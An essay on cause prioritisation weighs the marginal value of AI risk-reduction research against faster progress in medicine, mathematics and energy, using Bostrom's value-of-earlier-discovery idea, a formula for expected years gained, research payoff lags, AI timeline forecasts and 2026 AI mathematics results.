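# AI Risk Research or Faster Progress in Other Fields: Which Is Worth More if Powerful AI Is Coming

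## The question and the argument in outline

A young biologist can work on a treatment that should reach patients in 20 years, or retrain and work on making advanced AI safe. Cause prioritisation studies choices like this by asking where an extra year of work or an extra dollar does the most good. Much of the debate has taken place in and around effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of helping others. The usual considerations are how many people have the disease, how likely the treatment is to work, and how good the biologist is at biology, but the prospect of very capable AI also matters. If AI will be finding treatments by itself before the 20 years are up, the biologist's project may give patients little that they would not have had anyway. If the same AI could also kill those patients, someone should work on preventing that.

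### What the comparison is between

Powerful AI means AI that matches or exceeds the best human experts in most intellectual work and can act on its own for long periods. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the companies trying to build such a system, describes it more fully in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay about what could go right. It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It would carry out tasks lasting hours, days or weeks as a good employee does, asking when something is unclear. It would have no body, but it could order materials and run laboratory equipment through a computer. Millions of copies would each work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, which Amodei calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". His January 2026 essay on the risks, *The Adolescence of Technology*, uses the same definition.

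The number of copies matters a lot to the biologist because the 20-year project would be competing with something like a whole research field. Amodei also insists that the copies would design experiments, have robots or people carry them out, and invent new methods, as well as analyse other people's data.

The default trajectory is the course AI development would take without the extra effort being evaluated. It already includes some safety work, because AI companies do some for their own reasons and charities pay for more. The counterfactual value of the biologist's switch is only the difference it would make to that course. The treatment's value should be measured the same way, against a baseline that includes everyone else working on the disease and, if it comes in time, the AI.

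The biologist (or a donor) might support three kinds of work. Risk-reduction research aims to lower the chance that powerful AI causes a catastrophe. It consists of technical work, called safety research, and policy work. Sector-specific progress means advances in one field other than AI, such as medicine, energy or farming. Capability acceleration is work that makes powerful AI arrive sooner. It is included because someone who wants cures quickly and expects AI to supply them might do best to support it.

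The argument compares what one more career would add to each field, not the total value of the fields. Medicine has surely done more good than AI safety research, but one more biologist can still add little to it. Amodei borrows the economists' version of this point, that an air force that has run out of planes gains little from another pilot.

People disagree about whether an extra dollar or hour does more good in AI risk research or in other fields. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who funds work on AI risk, said in Palladium's *‘We Might Need to Regulate Concentrated Computing Power’* (2019) that the world offers no incentive to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue what people want. Very little effort had therefore gone into it, and there were probably still easy gains to be made. The field has grown since 2019, so fewer of them may remain. A commenter on *AI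 can solve all EA problems, so why keep focusing on them?*, a forum post that drew replies in 2025 ("EA" is effective altruism), argued that the next dollar or hour spent on AI has no expected effect on AI, while the same dollar does real good in global health.

### Where the argument comes from

Amodei began the 2024 essay by explaining why Anthropic talks so much more about AI's risks than about its benefits. The first reason is to "Maximize leverage". He argues that powerful market forces drive AI and many, though not all, of its benefits, so these look inevitable unless the risks derail everything. But the risks "are not predetermined and our actions can greatly change their likelihood," so attention should go to them, where it can make a difference.

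Amodei's remark about leverage concerns what to talk about. His three other reasons, that he does not want to sound like a propagandist, a prophet or a science-fiction enthusiast, have no bearing on what anyone should research. He does not tell biologists to change jobs, and he calls biology probably the area where scientific progress can most directly improve human life. The leverage remark supports career advice only if one also assumes that a researcher's work on the risks would shift the odds, and that a researcher's work on the benefits mostly would not speed them up.

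Tallinn came closer to the biologist's question in *Jaan Tallinn*, an April 2020 interview on the Manifold podcast. The host, Steve Hsu, asked for the strongest argument against worrying about AI risk. Tallinn answered that AI could be very helpful with the world's many problems, and that this was one of the reasons for choosing AI safety over biosafety. If we fixed every biological risk, we would still face the AI risk, whereas fixing the AI risk would give us very powerful AI, which could probably fix the biological risks as well. Tallinn added that, depending on the numbers, the benefits of AI might justify a gamble with everyone's life in an expected-value calculation. Tallinn did not accept that conclusion, but would not give it a probability of zero either.

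A year later, Tallinn gave the reason again, this time without the gamble. In the Future of Life Institute's *Jaan Tallinn on Avoiding Civilizational Pitfalls and Surviving the 21st Century* (2021), he called AI "the only meta technology" among the major risks, because getting it right would let us deal with the others. He was comparing threats to humanity, and ranked synthetic biology second. His reasoning does not automatically apply when the alternative to AI risk research is something like developing a treatment for arthritis.

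The forum poster argued that anyone who expects superintelligence, and expects it to share human values, should ask why they still spend time and money on problems it will probably solve. The first reply was that even if AI will wipe out all disease in five years, many children will die of malaria in the meantime. The poster agreed that malaria charities would be worth funding if we knew that AI was imminent and would end all disease, but the deciding factor for the poster was that we do not know how AI will turn out. This concession shifts the basis of the argument from AI's promise to its danger.

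### The five premises

Put together, and with the gaps filled in, these remarks come to something like this:

1. Powerful AI will probably arrive before much of today's research pays off.
2. If it goes well, it will solve most of the problems that sector-specific research works on, whatever we add now.
3. Whether it goes well is unsettled, and market forces will not settle it.
4. Research done now can change the odds, and we cannot leave all of that research to later AI.
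5. Its going well matters more than getting sector-specific progress a little sooner.

The conclusion is that the next researcher or dollar does more good in risk-reduction research than in medicine, energy or farming.

"Going well" has to mean both that humanity avoids existential catastrophe (extinction or an equally permanent loss of its prospects) and that people get to use the AI on problems like disease. The second condition is easy to forget. One commenter on the forum post asked whether the alignment problem would be solved for Vladimir Putin, Google or the philosopher Peter Singer. An AI that faithfully served a few owners might do nothing to reduce malaria.

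Premise 1 compares the date powerful AI arrives with the date the payoff lag ends. The payoff lag is the time between doing research and people benefiting from it. The premise is much more likely to hold for the biologist's treatment, which has a lag of 20 years, than for a mosquito net that protects a child this year. To reject it for a project like the net, one only has to believe that powerful AI won't arrive this year.

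The important words in premise 2 are "whatever we add now". The premise holds only if AI would cure the disease so soon that the biologist's work would hardly have brought the cure forward. This is because, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom has pointed out, the value of making a discovery is only the value of having it earlier.

Under premise 3, neither catastrophe nor success is certain. Someone who is sure of catastrophe has no more reason to do risk-reduction research than someone who is sure of success. The clause about markets rules out another possibility, that companies will make AI safe simply because customers and regulators will not accept anything else. In that case, the biologist would be duplicating work that was going to happen anyway.

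Premise 4 is in some tension with premise 2. If powerful AI will be so much better than we are at medical research that the biologist should leave it to the AI, why not leave safety research to the AI too? The argument needs deferral, meaning leaving a problem until AI can solve it better or more cheaply, to be sensible for cures but at least partly unwise for safety. The forum poster accepts the conclusion and wants more money for alignment, but expects automated AI labour to solve the problem and doubts that people can do so any time soon.

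Premise 5 is the only one that is mainly about values. Two people could agree on every date and probability in the other four premises and still disagree about this one, for example because one counts people in the far future and the other counts only people alive now.

### Undercutting and outweighing

The biologist's project could lose the comparison in two different ways. AI might *undercut* it by lowering the value the project would have had. Or AI risk work might *outweigh* it, if the treatment is worth as much as ever but risk-reduction research is worth more.

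Suppose that AI would deliver the treatment in year 18 and the biologist in year 20. Then AI has undercut the project completely. Now suppose that the treatment depends on 20 years of following patients, which no amount of intelligence can shorten. Starting today is as valuable as before, and the biologist might nevertheless do more good by taking a sliver off the risk of extinction. That would be outweighing. (Undercutting has less cheerful routes as well. A catastrophe could leave no patients to treat, or AI could change medicine and society so much that the project no longer fits the world it was meant for.)

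Hayley Clatterbuck co-wrote an essay for the research organisation Rethink Priorities arguing that AI does not, as a general rule, make work in other areas useless. One reader replied that this hardly mattered, because the main case for prioritising AI had always been that AI is a very big deal. The reader agreed that plenty of other work is about as valuable as before, but found it very plausible that AI work is nearly always more valuable. If so, AI work should take priority even if AI does not reduce the value of other work.

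Clatterbuck accepted that undercutting is not an important question for anyone who believes that "non-AI projects are never undercut but always outweighed", but doubted that the belief holds generally and gave two kinds of counterexample. Some large interventions, perhaps in factory farming or climate change, could have huge effects in places where AI will not help much. In other cases AI makes a project more valuable. Restricting the sale of ingredients for biological weapons is now a good bet but not a great one, because would-be attackers mainly lack knowledge. If AI supplies that knowledge, controlling the ingredients becomes much more important. The reader doubted that this happens often, and thought that a project that looked good before one considered AI would not usually look much better afterwards.

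Undercutting can also be partial. Another reader suggested that AI might remove 50 to 90 percent of the expected value of work in other areas, enough to justify moving a lot of money. Clatterbuck agreed that the prospect of an AI solution can greatly reduce the value of many projects, but would not apply a standard discount to everything, because that would replace one rule of thumb with another.

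A line of notation shows how the two ideas fit together. Risk-reduction research is the better choice when

Δp × V > G × B

where Δp is the change that one more researcher makes to the probability that AI goes well, and V is how much better the future is if it does. On the other side, G is the expected years gained, meaning how much earlier the treatment arrives because of the project, averaged over the possible dates at which AI would have delivered it. B is the good that one year of the treatment does. Undercutting is a claim about G, namely that it is small. Outweighing is the claim that the left side is bigger even if G is not small.

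The two versions therefore lean on different premises:

| Premise | If the case rests on undercutting | If the case rests on outweighing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI arrives before the research pays off | Needed | Not needed, as long as today's research still bears on AI when it comes |
| 2. AI solves sector problems anyway | Needed | Not needed, though it helps |
| 3. The outcome is unsettled | Needed, or switching gains nothing | Needed |
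| 4. Research now changes the odds | Needed, or switching gains nothing | Needed |
| 5. Going well matters more than a little speed | Needed unless G is zero | Needed, and in a stronger form if premise 2 fails |

The entries for premises 3 and 4 in the undercutting column matter because showing that the treatment is worthless does not show that safety research is worth something. If both are worthless, the biologist might as well stay in the lab. In the last row, the phrase "a little sooner" in premise 5 depends on premise 2. Without premise 2, the biologist's work might bring the treatment decades earlier, and AI risk work would have to be worth more than that whole gain.

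The case for accelerating AI capabilities draws on the same list of premises. Someone who accepts premise 2 but thinks that AI will go well regardless has little use for risk-reduction research and an excellent reason to want AI sooner. Even then, Amodei's point about market forces somewhat weakens the case for working on capabilities, since one more person may barely change the arrival date of something a whole industry is already racing to build. The gamble that Tallinn described to Hsu is harder to dismiss, because someone can take it while accepting that the outcome is unsettled and that a great deal depends on it. They dispute only premise 5, by weighing the value of getting AI's help soon against the chance that everyone dies.

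## What it is worth to make a discovery earlier

The expected years gained, G in the comparison above, are based on an idea in the last chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). The chapter opens with a colleague's joke that the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, indicates two things about the winner: "that he was capable of accomplishing something important, and that he didn't".

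Bostrom sees some truth in this, though not because the winners' theorems are unimportant. He thinks of a discovery as moving information from a later date to an earlier one. If someone else would have proved the theorem six months later, the value of the winner's discovery is whatever the world gained by having the theorem six months sooner. Bostrom grants that getting a solution even slightly sooner can be immensely valuable if people use it at once, as they presumably would with a cure. But when a theorem's only use is to help prove further theorems, getting it slightly sooner matters much only if those theorems are important and urgent.

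Not much in pure mathematics or metaphysics is urgent. Bostrom therefore suggests "deferred gratification", in which we leave some of the eternal questions to more capable successors, human or artificial, and meanwhile work on making sure that we have such successors. He explains in a footnote that he wants only some of the best minds to consider moving to problems where a little time makes a difference, not everyone to give up pure mathematics. Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on the book, summarised the point in *Superintelligence 29* (2015), writing that when we get the answer matters a lot for questions about AI safety but not much for many questions in mathematics and philosophy.

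The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends V*, expected the joke to anger many colleagues but sided with Bostrom, calling the view "wise and balanced". He also developed a point that Bostrom only partly states. If better minds would do better mathematics, someone who loves mathematics might do most for it by helping to create those minds. That sounds like an argument for speeding up AI capabilities, but when a commenter pressed him, Häggström doubted that a general push for AI research would be wise. He complained that too little of the existing AI research dealt with safety.

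### From the idea to a formula

Suppose other human researchers would get a cure to patients in year T, and a project brings the cure forward by a years, to year T − a. Each year of having the cure is worth B. Without powerful AI or catastrophes, the project would be worth a × B.

If the biologist's project moves the cure from year 20 to year 18, the gain to patients depends on when AI would otherwise have delivered the cure. If AI would have delivered it in year 25, patients still gain the full two years. If AI would have delivered it in year 19, they gain one year, and if in year 10, nothing. The gains are the same if, instead of a cure, AI brings a catastrophe that kills everyone. Patients will have had two extra years with the cure if the catastrophe happens in year 25, one if it happens in year 19, and none if it happens in year 10.

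So a moment t between T − a and T adds to the project's value only if neither event has happened by then. Nobody knows the dates in advance, but we can weight each moment by S(t), the probability that by year t AI has not delivered the cure and no catastrophe has made it moot. Adding up the weighted moments gives the expected years gained:

G = ∫ S(t) dt, from t = T − a to t = T

The project's expected value is B × G. If neither event could happen, S(t) would always be 1 and G would be a.

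People argue for undercutting both from hope (AI will cure the disease first) and from fear (AI will kill the patients first). Both arguments lower S(t) and so shrink the same integral. Suppose AI delivers the cure at a constant rate of c per year and catastrophe strikes at a constant rate of d per year. Then S(t) = exp(−(c + d)t), which depends only on the sum c + d. An optimist who sets c at 9% and d at 1% gets the same G as a pessimist who sets c at 1% and d at 9%. The two can agree about how little the biologist's treatment is worth and still disagree about what the biologist should do instead, because the value of risk-reduction research, Δp × V, depends on how much of the danger is real and avoidable.

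Take a total rate of 10% a year, so that S(t) = exp(−t/10). This is purely illustrative. It makes it about even odds that one of the two events has happened by year 7. Here are two projects that each bring a cure forward by two years:

| Project | Calculation | Expected years gained | Share of the possible 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves a cure from year 20 to year 18 | 10 × (e^−1.8 − e^−2.0) = 10 × (0.1653 − 0.1353) | 0.30 | 15% |
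| Moves a cure from year 4 to year 2 | 10 × (e^−0.2 − e^−0.4) = 10 × (0.8187 − 0.6703) | 1.48 | 74% |

Together, AI and catastrophe remove 85% of the slow project's value but only about a quarter of the fast one's. For the two projects to be worth the same, a year of the slow project's cure would have to do about five times as much good. So "AI will solve it anyway" can be a good objection to one medical project and a poor objection to another, even with the same forecast of when AI will arrive.

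The formula simplifies a good deal by assuming that every year of having the cure is worth the same and that patients get the cure as soon as AI finds it, although trials and manufacturing could take years. It also leaves out the benefit of freeing up other people. Grace notes that when you solve a problem, whoever would have solved it later does something else, which someone else might otherwise have done, and so on.

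The date T depends on what everyone else is working on. Two groups of mathematicians announced proofs of a conjecture by the physicist Giorgio Parisi on the same day. Häggström imagines that a second proof adds nothing and that without either group the proof would have come ten years later. He only remarks that it is strange that neither group made the proof arrive any earlier, since the other group had it too, yet together they made it arrive ten years earlier.

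I think some of the strangeness goes away if we value projects in advance, as anyone choosing a project has to.

Suppose each group had a 50% chance of success. Adding either group to the other then raised the chance of an early proof from 50% to 75%, which is worth 2.5 expected years. So each group's work was worth something when the group chose it. But the two together were worth 7.5 expected years, more than the 5 we get by adding their separate values. Values like these are fine for deciding what one more person should do, but we can't add them up to find what a whole field is worth.

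### Mathematics in 2026

When Bostrom wrote, no AI could do research mathematics. As late as February 2026, the Fields medallist Martin Hairer believed that mathematics was "quite 'safe'" because he had seen no plausible example of a language model coming up with a genuinely new idea, according to Computational Complexity's *The Future of Mathematics and Mathematicians* (2026).

On 8 September OpenAI announced that some 10,000 AI agents had taken 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the standard equations for fluids can produce infinite speeds. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude. Between September and that date, AI had helped settle hundreds of long-standing problems, according to Hindustan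 Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*. People had worked on some of these problems for decades, which raises the question of what their work was worth.

Alessandro Maria Masullo's work is close to a textbook case of undercutting. Masullo began looking for a proof of a generalised Riemann hypothesis in the first year of a doctorate at Stanford and worked on it without AI for almost 12 years. Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok* reports that Masullo was planning about another year of work when Alpöge's proof came out. Even if everything had gone to plan, Masullo would have finished around the end of 2027, a year after the AI, so the work gained no time on the part of the problem that both tackled. It may still gain some time elsewhere, because Masullo was aiming at a wider family of functions, though Alpöge expects to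 extend the new method as well. It is also unclear whether Masullo's plan would have worked. Masullo's former supervisor and colleagues decided to release the unfinished 940-page draft within hours of the announcement, and readers using AI soon found possible problems in it, as TechRadar's *Claude may have cracked a $1 million math problem* describes.

Masullo could hardly have been expected to see this coming, since almost no one did. Zvi Mowshowitz collected some of the predictions in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. A week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof in about 2035. A month before it, Terence Tao, probably the most famous living mathematician, had suggested "maybe 2050". Using those dates in the formula would have put S(t) close to 1 for the next year or two, which would have been a reason for Masullo to carry on. The formula is no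 more reliable than the guess about AI that goes into it, so its answer can be sensible in advance and look terrible afterwards.

Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist at Cambridge, and his group had been trying to get computers to prove interesting theorems by studying how people find proofs. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) admits that one of the main motivations for this work has disappeared, since language models can now prove such theorems without any of the group's insights. He still thinks it is valuable to understand how people find proofs.

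Grace asked her reading group whether potential Fields medallists should move into AI safety research, and one reader replied, "Why not actual fields medalists?" BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize* reports that in July 2026 Tsimerman received the medal and announced that he was leaving the University of Toronto to work on AI safety at OpenAI. According to Qubit's *Elnyerte a matematika Nobel-díját, aztán bejelentette, hogy az OpenAI-hoz igazol* (2026), his reasons included an undercutting one, that he had watched AI solve problems he might have worked on himself, and an outweighing one, that he had come to think the risks were enormous. He also described a kind of grief at seeing the old problems solved.

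Other human work helped the AI. In a 2021 dissertation, Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed a way of attacking fluid equations without computers, when most of the field relied on them. By 2023 he and his former supervisor, Diego Córdoba, had used it to show that a related set of equations can produce infinite speeds. They did this by combining an endless cascade of well-behaved solutions into one that was not well behaved. Their result needed an outside force too messy for the rules of the Navier–Stokes problem, so the remaining step was to find a smooth one. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, both OpenAI and a rival team, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, relied heavily on this work. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. Alpöge also describes the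 argument in the Riemann proof as a descendant of one that the mathematician Stepanov had used on a simpler version of that problem.

The formula misses this kind of contribution because it treats the date of the AI's solution as fixed. Martínez-Zoroa did not finish the problem before the AI, so the formula assigns his work no value, but he may well have made the AI finish sooner. We can correct this by adding the time by which a project brings forward the AI's own solution. Bostrom's reasoning then applies again, because the dissertation saved the agents only as long as they would have needed to invent the cascade themselves. Nobody knows whether that is closer to a week or five years, though both teams built on the same human idea, which is some evidence that it would have been hard to replace.

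A biologist's 20-year project can produce useful measurements in year 3, and an AI that arrives in year 10 could start from them. The project would then be worth more than you would guess from its finishing date, if the AI could not have got the same measurements quickly itself.

### What else the formula leaves out

Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields medallists, including Hairer, objected to the way AI companies were using mathematics. Their statement, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao et al., 2026), calls solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding. According to the signatories, a solution to a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new ideas, which mathematicians would then spend years discussing and simplifying until a student could learn them from a textbook. A machine that quickly produces true-or-false verdicts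 may skip all of that.

If they are right, a proof can arrive long before the understanding that mathematicians wanted from it. The Riemann proof runs to about 17 million lines of computer code. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two groups responsible for the proof-checking software certified it within a day, but that no human yet fully understands it. A human proof that showed why the hypothesis is true could therefore still be worth having. We can keep the formula by counting the problem as solved only when people understand the solution, which pushes back the date when AI solves it.

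It may not push the date back very far. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), the mathematician M. Levent Doğan replies to the declaration by asking why we should expect AI to become extremely good at proving theorems without also learning to explain them. Researchers have already begun producing shorter versions of the Riemann proof. The declaration gives a good reason not to treat a certified proof as enough, but a weaker reason to think that human mathematicians will supply the understanding decades before AI does.

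#### Training people

Gowers agrees with the medallists that people learn a lot from problems they fail to solve. At about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with the case of cubes. He failed, but while playing with the differences between successive cubes he found a pattern that later came up in class, and he understood it much better for having discovered it himself. Euler had settled the case of cubes more than 200 years earlier, so by Bostrom's measure even a successful proof would have been worth nothing, but the attempt helped to train a future Fields medallist.

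The story also shows that a solved problem can still be good practice. But AI may use up the problems on which a student can practise and make an original contribution at the same time. Tao worries, in a comment that Simon Willison (2026) reproduces, that people are now mining good open problems "in a non-renewable fashion". Tao adds that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it, which gives researchers a reason to keep promising ideas to themselves. On this view an early solution can do some harm, and B should include that harm as a negative term.

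The benefits of training also come late, however. A doctoral student learns to do research for a 40-year career, and if AI does most of that research, the training loses value along with the discoveries. It keeps more of its value if the skills are useful elsewhere, as Tsimerman evidently hopes his will be in AI safety.

#### By-products

Tao also said in March 2026 that problems like the Riemann hypothesis are prized partly because solving them should require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between old types (quoted in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). The new mathematics could matter more than the answer. In Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods*, Hugo Duminil-Copin, another signatory, compares an AI proof to being airdropped on the summit of Everest instead of climbing it.

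By-products can take a very long time to appear. One of Häggström's commenters gave the example of the Perron–Frobenius theorem, a result about grids of numbers that was roughly a century old by 2014 and that Google's early search engine relied on. The commenter thought that finding the theorem 50 years later would have made no difference, but that a 200-year delay would have mattered. Häggström conceded that working this out in advance is horribly difficult, but replied that researchers have to choose their problems under uncertainty anyway.

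To allow for late uses, we can let the value of a solution change over time and replace B × G with the integral of B(t) × S(t). For the Perron–Frobenius theorem, B(t) would be small for most of a century and then large. But if a theorem will first be used in 90 years and AI could supply it in 20, proving it now does nothing for that use. By-products that people can use within a few years are a better reason to start today.

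#### Understanding for its own sake

Some people value knowledge whether or not anyone uses it. Bostrom accepts this, and the formula can include this value in B. If the universe is better once someone knows why the Riemann hypothesis is true, then finding out a few years earlier makes it better for those extra years. But this gives no reason to prefer that a human make the discovery.

Häggström considered a stronger objection, that the value lies in the process of discovery, which ordinary humans have to carry out. He rejected it as arbitrary and "more than a little anthropochauvinistic". He admitted that he found games between human chess champions far more thrilling than games between stronger computers, and thought people might feel the same way about music or novels. But almost no one except professional mathematicians can enjoy a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and he did not think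 taxpayers should fund mathematics just because mathematicians enjoy it. One commenter disagreed completely, arguing that mathematics is the human struggle to understand and that theorems are a by-product.

This disagreement is about what to value, and the 2026 results have not settled it. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind whose reply to the declaration appears alongside Doğan's, calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury" and welcomes machine-made truths that people can use. Gowers says mathematicians range from those who want understanding so that they can solve problems to those who solve problems so that they can understand. He does not want to tell either group that it is wrong.

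This is much less of a problem in medicine. Biologists may love their work as much as mathematicians do, but patients want the treatment, and few will care whether a person or a machine discovered it.

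## How long research takes to pay off, and when waiting is better

The biologist's 20-year payoff lag is only an example. For real health research, people usually quote an average of 17 years from research to medical practice.

### Where the 17 years come from

*The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 papers on delays in health research and found the 17-year figure in three of them, each time for a different delay. Balas and Bohen estimated the time from original research to use in practice by adding up other people's figures for the separate stages. Grant's team started with papers on the care of newborn babies and followed the references back through four generations of earlier papers, so they measured the time between pieces of research, not the time until hospitals used the results. Wratschko gave 17 years as the longest time from discovering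 a drug to selling it.

Morris and colleagues wondered whether this agreement was a coincidence. One explanation they offer is that citation indexes and people's memories only go back so far, which makes longer lags hard to measure and the averages more similar. They also checked Balas and Bohen's sum and found that one stage had taken 6 to 13 years, which makes the total 17 to 23 years. None of the other papers followed research into practice.

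The estimated delay depends at least as much on where the count starts. Cockburn and Henderson, also in the review, counted from the science that made a drug possible and found that the drug reached the market 11 to 67 years later, with a mean of 28. DiMasi's team counted from the first clinical tests and got about eight years. The longer figure applies to a biologist who is still looking for a drug.

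In *How long does biomedical research take?*, Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues (2015) tried to time whole histories in the same way. They measured from when someone identified a specific intervention to test until Britain began a national effort to introduce it. Early treatment services for schizophrenia took 18 years, the shortest time among their seven case studies. The drugs olanzapine and amlodipine took 20 and 23 years, and cognitive behavioural therapy for depression took 49. For amlodipine, 17 of the 23 years came after the first large trial started.

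These figures probably overstate how long it takes for any patients to benefit. Olanzapine was on sale in Britain for years before its official recommendation in 2002, and patients who took it in those years could already benefit.

### Patents, energy and farming

Outside medicine, researchers have mostly timed the step from a scientific paper to a patent. Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones of the Kellogg School used citations to link 32 million papers to nearly 5 million American patents. According to Kellogg Insight's *The Surprisingly Short Journey from Ivory Tower to Patent Office* (2017), about six years passed on average between a paper and a patent application that cited it directly. When the link ran through other papers or patents, the gap was typically up to 20 years. Of the papers cited at least once, 80% led to a patent directly or indirectly.

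*Tracing the Linkages Between Scientific Research and Energy Innovations* (Perrons, Jaffe and Le, 2020) applied a similar method to energy. It found that the average lag between scientific findings and the clean-energy patents that use them has grown from about five years to about eight since the 1980s.

A patent doesn't pay off until someone turns it into a product and sells it. A citation also doesn't prove that the inventor needed the paper. The six and eight years are best read as lower limits on the average time to a benefit.

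Crop research tends to be slow because breeders often get only one or two generations a year, and farmers then have to decide to plant the new variety. Fruit trees take even longer.

Research Impact Canada's *17 years from research to impact* gives figures for how long research in many subjects took to have an impact, based on case studies from Hong Kong's universities. Health research took 14 years on average, ranging from 11 in Chinese medicine to 19 in dentistry, while some other subjects took 7. The universities presumably chose success stories for these case studies.

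### Why averages mislead

Most of the health studies also start from a success and work backwards, so they leave out research that never led to anything. Even among successes, the delay varies widely. One research group covered in Morris and colleagues' review traced very highly cited medical studies back to the first description of the treatment. The median gap was 24 years, and the middle half ranged from 14 to 44. Doctors can also use a treatment without any evidence that it works, as they did for 25 years when they gave heart-attack patients lidocaine as a precaution.

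This spread affects how much medical research AI would make redundant. Suppose half of all projects pay off in 7 years and half in 27, for an average of 17. If AI delivered every cure in year 14, a project that took the average time would pay off three years too late, but half of the projects would already have been helping patients for seven years.

Using the mean lag is still a mistake when the date of powerful AI is uncertain, though a smaller one. With the illustrative 10% yearly chance of AI delivering the cure or a catastrophe, a project that pays off in year 17 has an 18% chance of doing so before either happens. The 7-year and 27-year projects have chances of 50% and 7%, an average of 28%. Using the mean lag would therefore make medical research look much less worthwhile than it is. A biologist can also choose a project likely to pay off sooner than average, since testing an old drug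 on a new disease is usually much quicker than looking for an unknown receptor.

### When powerful AI might arrive

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030 and thinks 2027 is plausible. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He changed his mind largely because of AI's results in mathematics. He argues that persistence on well-defined problems helps in AI research as it does in mathematics, so AI should soon be able to speed up its own development.

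Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is less convinced by that last step. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he doubts that better software alone, running on a roughly fixed stock of computers, would produce a huge burst of progress. He puts the chance of this happening within three years at 10 to 20%, while his opponent, Daniel Kokotajlo, puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Full automation seems to include physical work, so it is probably harder to reach than powerful AI, and Erdil may expect powerful AI some years before 2040.

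Kokotajlo belongs to the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all the group's forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows things down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They are few and work together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a broad survey would be. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

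The same group's forecast was quite different in January, when The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* reported that its model put superintelligence in 2034. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The biggest reason for the November change was a report by the evaluation organisation METR, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI.

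Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such forecasts overstate AI's progress. Naam says data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real, messy work than the forecasts imply, and that the gap widened between June and October. This is a good reason to keep some weight on later dates like Erdil's, but not to ignore the earlier ones, since many forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics.

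Here is roughly where the measured lags put research that starts at the beginning of 2027:

| Work started now | Lag | Payoff | Before 2030? | Before 2040? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handing out something that works, such as mosquito nets | Under 1 year | 2027 | Yes | Yes |
| Science that a patent cites directly | 6 years to a patent | After 2033 | No | Often |
| Clean-energy science | 8 years to a patent | After 2035 | No | If products follow quickly |
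| Health research, Hong Kong average | 14 years | 2041 | No | Narrowly misses |
| Health research, the usual figure | 17 years | 2044 | No | No |
| A new drug, at amlodipine's pace | 23 years | 2050 | No | No |

If Patel is right, almost nothing that is still a research idea today will pay off before powerful AI arrives, except projects near completion, such as a treatment already in its last trial. If powerful AI comes in 2040, a good deal of applied energy research will pay off before then, as will quick medical projects, but most new drugs will come too late. Most basic biology will pay off too late for either date. If anything, the table overstates AI's advantage, because it compares payoffs with the year AI arrives rather than the later year when AI's own cures reach patients.

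### The wait calculation

Starting a project later normally means finishing it later, so expecting it to pay off only after powerful AI arrives is not in itself a reason to delay it. But if your tools improve fast enough, a project you start later can finish sooner.

In a half-joking paper that, by its own footnote, took two days to write, Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (1999), in *The Effects of Moore’s Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, worked out when this happens with computers. They assume that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 18 months. Suppose a calculation would take N months on the best machine you can afford today. If you wait s months before buying, your machine will be 2^(s/18) times as fast, and you will finish after

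s + N × 2^(−s/18) months.

Waiting a month costs you a month. It also gets you a slightly faster machine, which at the start takes about N × (ln 2)/18 months off the running time. The saving is bigger than the cost when

N > 18/ln 2 ≈ 26 months.

A computation that would take less than 26 months finishes soonest if you start it now. For a longer one, the best wait is 26 × ln(N/26) months, where N is the number of months it would take if started now. The computation then takes 26 months, whatever its original length. Someone with a 41-month job can wait a year and still finish three months sooner than by starting now. If the biologist's 20-year project were a computation, the best plan would be to wait almost five years and then finish it in a little over two.

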